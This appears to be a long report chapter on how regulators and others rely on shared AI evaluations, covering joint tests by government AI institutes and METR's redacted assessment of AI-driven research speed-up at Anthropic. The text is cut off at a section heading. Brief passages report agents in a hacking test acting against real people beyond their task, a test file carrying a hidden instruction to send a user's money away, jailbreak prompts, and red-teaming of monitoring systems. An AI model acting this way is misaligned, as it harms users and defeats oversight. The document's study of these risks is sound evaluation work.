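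With more customers, each hopes that someone else will pay for the check. Spending $2,000 on it is worthwhile for a customer only if there is at least a 20% chance that nobody else will check. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the customers are all alike and cannot coordinate, the stable outcome is that each checks with a probability that leaves exactly a 20% chance that none of the others do. With *n* customers, each therefore skips the check with probability 0.2 raised to the power 1/(*n* − 1).

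| Customers | Chance that a given customer checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A report with 100 readers is therefore less likely to be checked than a report with one reader, even though it would do 100 times as much damage if it were false.

The real situation may be worse, because the calculation assumes that a customer who finds a fault tells the others. A company that doubts a supplier can buy from someone else without warning the others. It may not know who the other customers are, confidentiality terms may stop it from sharing the report, and an accusation could bring a lawsuit. The remaining customers hear no complaints and may take this as a sign that the report is sound.

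If the hundred customers appointed one checker and split the bill, each would pay $20 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. Customers who don't know one another would struggle to arrange this, but the few regulators and certifiers that rely on an AI evaluation could. They would need to agree in writing who repeats which tests, and that whoever finds a fault must tell the rest.

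## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Joint tests by government AI institutes are the closest AI has come to several public bodies using one evaluation. Unlike customers who share a SOC 2 report, who rarely know one another, these institutes work together regularly. Ten of them belong to a network founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

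### The American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that each institute ran its own tests on the Claude model. The two teams compared methods and findings, gave Anthropic their first results before release, and published a single report with a separate account of each institute's work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report doing much the same for o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the description "separate but complementary tests".

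The institutes tested the model's hacking ability separately. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them developed privately, and rated their difficulty by the skill a person would need. The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges. Both counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Challenges | New model | Best comparison model |
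|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| o1 | British, technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | British, cybersecurity apprentice | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | American, Cybench | 45% | 35% |

The British and American tests compared the models differently, which an overseer with only one set of results would have missed. The new Claude model was better at hacking than its rivals in the British tests but slightly worse in the American ones, where it was only one challenge behind, solving 13 of 40 (32.5%) against 14 (35%) for the best comparison model. The disagreement over o1 was larger. It solved four more of the American tests' Cybench challenges than the best comparison model, but did worse on the easier British challenges.

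Neither report describes an institute using the other's results in place of its own. In biology, only the American institute published results for the Claude model. The British institute withheld its findings, so outsiders could not compare the two. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate to release.

Experts from two other US government agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, examined the work on o1. They read records of the hacking attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, so they did not have to take the success rate on trust.

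### How three institutes came to agree on a score

The network's first exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how to test together, and they knew some of the benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model.

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

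| Institute | First score | Score after joint debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

To find out why Singapore's score was so much lower, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. The gap came from differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model's answers run. Either can cause the model to be marked wrong on a question it can answer, for instance if the program cuts it off before it finishes. Singapore corrected its set-up, and its failure rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. The original set-up had therefore caused about six in ten of the failures Singapore first recorded.

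This was re-performance, and it worked because the institutes had not all used the same program. An outsider could also have found the problem without access to the model. If about 6.3% of Singapore's marks were wrong, a person who checked the marks on 47 randomly chosen answers by hand would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong mark.

The correction also shows that mistakes such as faulty parsing and short limits usually make a model look less capable than it is. This does little harm in a maths test, but in a test of hacking or biological weapons it would falsely reassure every overseer.

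The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see how much the wording affected the score. The British institute gave basic instructions and no worked examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute spent longer on its prompt, gave detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7.

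None of these scores is a mistake. The American score is the best guide to what the model can do with some effort, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. The two scores were 9.4 points apart, but the institutes gave margins of only 0.3 to 0.4 points for them. Those margins don't cover the choice of prompt, so an overseer who took them as the whole uncertainty would be far too confident. US AISI and UK AISI similarly warned that the error bars on o1's results left out the effect of designing the agent differently.

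### One institute runs the tests, the others read the answers

In early 2025 nine institutes tested whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, work in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They used about 700 prompts in English and translated them into nine other languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards).

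Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and sent out the models' answers with a guide for judging them. The other institutes relied on Singapore to run the models properly, but they independently judged the answers in languages their staff knew well. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

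Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. These repeats can show whether a result depends on the computing set-up, but they can't reveal a poor translation because both institutes used the same translated prompts as Singapore.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and that Britain led the tests of hacking. The United States did not take part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The other two were Australia and Britain.

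To test for fraud and leaks, the Singaporean team gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. For example, an agent might have to summarise a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger agent behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%. However, refusing a malicious task counted as a pass, while refusing a harmless one counted as a failure. An agent could also fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools. The French team therefore found a single pass rate extremely difficult to interpret.

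To test hacking, the three institutes ran two openly available models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They started with the same settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each institute varied different settings. Because they mostly divided the work, this exercise gives less evidence than the pilot about whether institutes working separately get the same answer.

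### Which settings changed the scores

In the 2024 and 2025 tests, some settings mattered a lot while others hardly mattered. Temperature, which appears in the table, controls how random a model's output is. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes.

| Setting | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction and length limit | Llama, maths | Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% |
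| Prompt and worked examples | Llama, reading | Scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Number of attempts | o1, Cybench | 35% for an average attempt, 45% for at least one success in ten |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Agents, Intercode | One model's average score fell by about 39% |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Agents, hacking | Almost no extra successes |
| Loss of one software tool | Agents, hacking | No significant effect overall, because agents found ways around it |
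| Automated instead of human scoring | Agents, fraud and leaks | The scorers disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the AI judge and language |

These effects may not hold for other models. A bigger token budget did not help the 2025 agents, but a more capable model might use it to finish a long attack. Seah and colleagues advise testing a few typical tasks with different settings before running a full evaluation.

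The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. On about half of the Intercode challenges, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the average success rate would understate the danger.

Scoring is a separate problem. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, and one recorded an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent started a harmful task. But people also disagreed, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two institutes could run identical tests and report different results because they disagree about what counts as harm.

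Even a joint report can contain a simple mistake. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E and hardly affected the one they call F, but their list of key findings reverses the two models. A regulator who relied on that list would draw the wrong conclusion about both, although the same report contains the evidence needed to correct it.

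### What the institutes have agreed on

The institutes have made the most progress on testing methods. CAISI hosted a meeting in December 2025 that produced what NIST (2026) called a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first completed guidance when members met in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation, keep logs and find bugs. Members planned to work on agents next, so their agreement does not yet cover agent tests, which matter most for hacking.

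The institutes have agreed on results much less often. The clearest example of agreement is the pilot's maths scores, and even there the British and American figures differed by 1.6 points. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published joint exercises after July 2025.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), however, covers a more recent model and carries both institutes' names. It includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. A joint assessment is useful to other overseers because both institutes endorse it, but it counts as two confirmations only if both ran the tests.

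No published exercise shows an institute accepting another's conclusion as a sufficient basis for its own decision. Members used Singapore's test runs in place of some of their own work, but they were studying methods and had no decision to make. The joint tests show that public bodies can share test runs and correct each other's scores, but they provide little evidence of how a regulator would act if it had to approve or restrict a model based on a foreign institute's report.

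Formal access to unreleased models is still mostly arranged between one government and one company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI signed earlier agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

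Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which makes it easier to find out what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the US government may take part, so several agencies can share one test. NIST did not mention a role for foreign institutes. CAISI has said that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A foreign institute should consider this when assessing CAISI's objectivity, particularly if the model comes from an American company or a Chinese competitor.

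### The case for specialisation

Most countries could not build an institute that tests everything. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most had reasonable institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. They want countries to coordinate so that evaluations produce comparable and reviewable evidence. If one institute specialised in hacking and another in biology, each could afford better staff and more secure facilities than a general institute with the same budget.

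Some institutes also have expertise that others lack. In the agent exercise, Canada's Farsi speakers noticed that when the user's own request was harmless, hidden malicious instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, rather than safer. Translated tools often failed, and agents that began a harmful task frequently got only partway. The Canadian team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. An institute without Farsi speakers could easily have reported the higher pass rate in Farsi as a strength.

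Specialisation makes the whole group depend on each specialist. In August 2026 Britain's institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but any overseer that relied entirely on Britain for hacking tests would have had to wait.

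A specialist can also lose access to models. In September, Kelly reported that Anthropic would withhold a new model from the British institute, the second such refusal within a month. That December, the institute still published findings from pre-deployment tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026). A second institute with some ability in the same field would be a useful backup.

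Institutes that never run models may find it hard to check the work of those that do. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran and scored the tasks. Public records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more, but it would leave more institutes able to check the others.

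### Can shared methods create shared blind spots?

If the institutes all follow the same guidance and use the same tasks, their results will agree more often, including when they are all wrong. The agent exercise gives some evidence of how this could happen. One Intercode challenge told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py. This mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another challenge, the agents needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten times.

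Seah and colleagues searched the records for signs of such problems and found them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around many of them, so the faults did not necessarily cause all these failures. But another institute that repeated the faulty challenges would have run into the same obstacles, and its matching score would have seemed to confirm the first result.

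The institutes also share software. The agent exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench and CAISI's agents for it, even though the United States did not take part. A bug in that code could have affected the results of Australia, Britain and the EU alike.

AI judges can have the same effect. In the agent exercise, they disagreed with people most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that those best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya's institute used scoring tools that Singapore had built.

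Common methods still have advantages. When institutes record their settings in the same way, they can see why their scores differ, and several teams reading the same transcripts are more likely to notice a missing file. The danger comes mainly from sharing the parts of a test that can produce a wrong result without anyone noticing, such as the tasks and the scoring program. In the pilot, the institutes looked for a bug because their scores differed. If all three had used Singapore's original program, they would probably all have got scores of about 90% and had no reason to investigate.

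The institutes could therefore standardise what they record while writing some of their tasks and scoring code separately. They could also publish their plans before testing, as members discussed after the pilot, so that nobody is tempted to adjust a test until it matches the others. Private tasks like Britain's are especially valuable because they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but accepts that evaluators must withhold dangerous material such as datasets on biological weapons. An institute with secret tasks could still let another institute's cleared staff choose a sample of transcripts and rescore them.

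## METR at Anthropic: one evaluator whose findings many use

Government institutes mostly test models that a company hands over. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has also worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The question matters to many overseers because a company whose models help build better models could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for.

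METR published its answer on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it has since refused to show the full version to a British parliamentary committee. Overseers who want to use the report therefore cannot check much of the evidence for METR's conclusion.

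### What METR could see

METR's staff at Anthropic are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this material and tell the public their conclusions.

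METR's study of Anthropic's research took just over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on staffing, computing power and the use of AI. It described its access as "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

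The team was still small. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. EASA's review of the modified 737 MAX would have taken roughly 60 times as much work if its 20 or so experts did nothing else. METR's question was narrower, but there were no established methods for measuring what it was studying.

### How METR reached a figure of two

METR's main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

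The figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR combined these results with the evidence it could not publish and estimated "around twice" for well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the rate of progress would have risen by 20% without AI, and AI added the other 80 percentage points of the doubling.

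The conclusion is therefore more an expert judgement than a measurement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view, which implies that some did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain.

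### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

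In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

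METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had written in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

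The evidence is much too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Treating METR's interval for the benchmark scores as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. An overseer who read only the public risk report would have thought that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold. Correcting this impression required someone who could compare the public and private versions, and could not have been done by testing the models.

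METR had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later issued an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. These disagreements are better evidence of METR's objectivity than a policy on conflicts of interest would be, because they show how METR behaved when its findings were unwelcome.

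### What Anthropic could remove

METR published three assessments of Anthropic within about two weeks, not all on the same terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement, and they describe their review as fairly light.

| METR's assessment | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
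|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could block publication or remove any part | Nothing |
| Review of the automated research section, 5 November | The private risk report and other internal data | Could remove any non-public information | METR describes every removal that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could remove any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

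Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, though it had the most power over it. It had less power over the acceleration assessment but removed the most from it, probably because METR had seen far more secret material. A company's right to redact matters more as an evaluator's access improves, so an overseer should not assume from deep access alone that it will learn more.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications under the new arrangement. This is an improvement, because outsiders might never hear of a review that a company had blocked. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. For the November assessments, however, this power covered any non-public information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

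METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Mowshowitz points out that one gap is the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. This gap is serious because an overseer planning for next year needs to know whether the acceleration will continue.

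Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible reason for both safety and commercial purposes. If METR had published a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress, competitors might have used it to do the same. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and readers can't tell which reason applies without seeing the redacted material.

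### Parliament asks for the full report

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the report or the missing information. It accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off it continues to assess.

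The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure matters because Anthropic's stated worry is that other developers will learn its methods, and a reader bound to secrecy poses much less of a risk than a public website. Some risk remains, since committees can leak and each additional copy could be stolen. Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few technically trained readers study the report at its offices without taking a copy. Auditors can accept a similar arrangement, in which they discuss another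 firm's work without taking its files.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can end the access

METR's donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It does use significant amounts of free tokens to run the companies' models, including tokens Anthropic supplied for the acceleration assessment.

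Anthropic's other arrangements are less independent financially. It has hired the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The difficulty is the same as in the breast implant case, where a manufacturer paid TÜV Rheinland.

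Scope is harder to determine than payment. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it chooses what to criticise, but it starts from claims that Anthropic decided to make, so a risk that Anthropic never wrote about could fall outside the review. The acceleration assessment began with a broader question, and METR could collect data and interview people to answer it. An overseer should therefore ask what prompted an assessment as well as whether the company edited it.

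Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, stresses that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This gives Anthropic some influence over METR even though it pays METR nothing. METR's findings are valuable to donors, governments and the public because of its access, so METR has a reason to avoid losing it. METR also has some influence over Anthropic, which has publicly committed itself to embedded evaluators and would find it embarrassing to throw METR out after a critical report.

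Very few people have seen the full report. METR's project team has, and Anthropic must have seen it to decide what to remove. Even Cotra had to rely on the public version. A second evaluator with the same access could check the removed evidence without making it public, and Anthropic would not have to share its secrets with every overseer.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR and three others. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot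 fell short.

Each evaluator has its own agreed scope. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who control them, is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, during training and when OpenAI uses the models internally. A team from Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other evaluator, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models.

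OpenAI has set out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is similar to METR's right to describe what Anthropic removed. Both rights protect readers by letting an evaluator at least tell them when it could not examine something important.

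Four evaluators are less likely than one to miss a problem because of a blind spot, and OpenAI would find it harder to influence all of them. But if each sees only its own part, nobody may notice a problem that spans several parts, which is how the FAA came to overlook the importance of MCAS. OpenAI's evaluators could reduce this danger by comparing findings, if their agreements allow it.

Earlier work with a company can also affect an evaluator's objectivity. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training meant to prevent scheming. This gives its staff valuable experience, but if they now examine models that had such training, they will partly be checking their own earlier findings.

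### Is METR too close to the companies?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because of its social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

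METR replies that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps an overseer decide how much weight to give a finding, but it doesn't make the evaluator more impartial. A better remedy is to keep people with close ties to a company off the team that assesses it. But most of the experts in the field know one another, so a strict rule might leave METR without its most capable staff.

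METR's conduct at Anthropic is a partial answer to the criticism. METR twice found fault with the company's reasoning about automated research, and its November conclusion went against its own expectations, so it does not seem to have been trying to confirm what it already believed. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

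It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid progress is a safety warning and could bring the company under stricter rules. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. So an overseer can't correct for bias simply by assuming the truth is worse than the company would wish.

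Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no power of its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors act for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish its findings. If Anthropic ignores them, somebody else has to act. Gyges is right, but this is mainly an argument for also having overseers with legal powers, who would still need someone to find the facts.

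Competence is a separate question. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the independence of the field. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly told EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR has as much relevant experience as almost anyone, but nobody else can repeat the central parts of its acceleration assessment because they depend on data that Anthropic keeps private.

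### Outside work that is not independent assurance

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes three roles for an outside assessor: confirming a developer's claim, testing the claim by another method, or supplementing the developer's staff. Each role gives an overseer something different.

In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR mainly checked whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions. Such a review can expose bad reasoning, but the reviewer may repeat errors in the underlying data.

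In the acceleration assessment, METR went further by doing its own analysis and interviewing staff, which comes closer to testing Anthropic's claim by another method. The assessment was only partly independent, however, because Anthropic had produced most of the data. METR's calculation with models from all developers gave a noticeably lower figure, which helps readers see a weakness they might otherwise have missed.

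METR has also helped companies find weaknesses in their defences. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. This is valuable work, and the companies' own staff might not have found those weaknesses.

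Two people who find several holes in three weeks have shown that the monitoring had holes, but not how many remain or whether the company fixed the ones they found. Such an exercise therefore does not establish that the monitoring is adequate. An overseer who reads that "METR tested the monitoring system" should ask whether METR was judging the system or helping to improve it.

### Two ways to grade the assessments

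In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident one can be in an audit's findings. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited inside information. Level 2 requires deeper access and covers more of the organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and consider level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

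At level 3, auditors verify even more for themselves instead of taking the company's word. At level 4, verification is continuous and is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

METR's October review of the misalignment section reaches level 1 at best, because it rests on a single internal document. The acceleration assessment comes closer to level 2. METR had weeks of access to several kinds of data and could question staff, but it examined one issue, not the company's safety practices as a whole. The assessment is still far from level 4 because, although interviews make a false figure harder to sustain, a company determined to mislead METR could have withheld a dataset or prepared its staff.

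Ghanem and Al-Bander's September 2026 protocol grades an audit on the auditor's impartiality, on how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and on the quality of the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so excellent evidence cannot make up for a biased auditor. Financial auditors similarly do not let objectivity compensate for a lack of competence.

METR would probably get a middling grade for impartiality. It takes no money from Anthropic and has criticised the company, but it has social ties to AI companies and depends on their goodwill for access.

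METR's evaluators were human, but they used most of Anthropic's free tokens for data analysis, so Anthropic's models presumably helped to analyse data about Anthropic's models. There is no sign that the models distorted anything, and METR's staff remained responsible for the results. Still, a model that systematically misread a certain kind of record could have introduced an error. METR could easily check for this by repeating the important analyses with another developer's model or with ordinary statistical software.

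The grade for evidence depends on how much of it each party has seen. METR's project team saw internal data and spoke to the people who produced it, so its evidence was strong. The Commons committee has seen only the parts of the report that Anthropic left in. For the committee, evidence is probably the lowest of the three grades and so sets the overall grade. If Anthropic lets the committee read the full report, the overall grade will rise to the lower of the grades for impartiality and shared technology.

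A single published grade would hide this difference. The Assurance Levels have the same drawback, since they describe what the auditor could learn. A level 2 audit may give a reader much less than level 2 confidence if the public version omits most of the evidence.

### What an overseer can conclude from the redacted report

An overseer can reasonably conclude that a competent team with unusual access believes Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and that Anthropic broadly agrees. It can also use the public benchmark analysis to decide whether 1.9 fairly summarizes results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. But it can't judge whether the hidden evidence justifies METR's greater confidence in a figure near two.

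Suppose ten analyses support a conclusion, and one contains a serious error that any careful reader would notice. An overseer who can read only four of them has a 40% chance of finding it. The real situation is worse because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, so an overseer could thoroughly check what remains and still miss a serious error.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. The acceleration finding is a warning, and a regulator can respond by asking Anthropic for more frequent reports or by bringing forward its own plans. It will have lost little if the true figure turns out to be 1.3, so it needs less certainty to take these steps than it would to relax its oversight.

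METR's finding that catastrophic risks from the July models were low is reassuring, but an error in it could do serious harm. An overseer that wants to rely on the finding instead of doing its own work should ask to see the evidence or have someone it trusts read it. The finding applies only to those models at that time, and METR's own estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving is a good reason not to apply it to the next ones.

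Anthropic's agreement with METR adds little evidence, because both looked at the same data. An overseer who treated Anthropic's letter to the committee as a second confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice. The same is true of the analyses by commentators such as Cotra and Mowshowitz, which were thoughtful but based on the public report.

### When many overseers depend on a few evaluators

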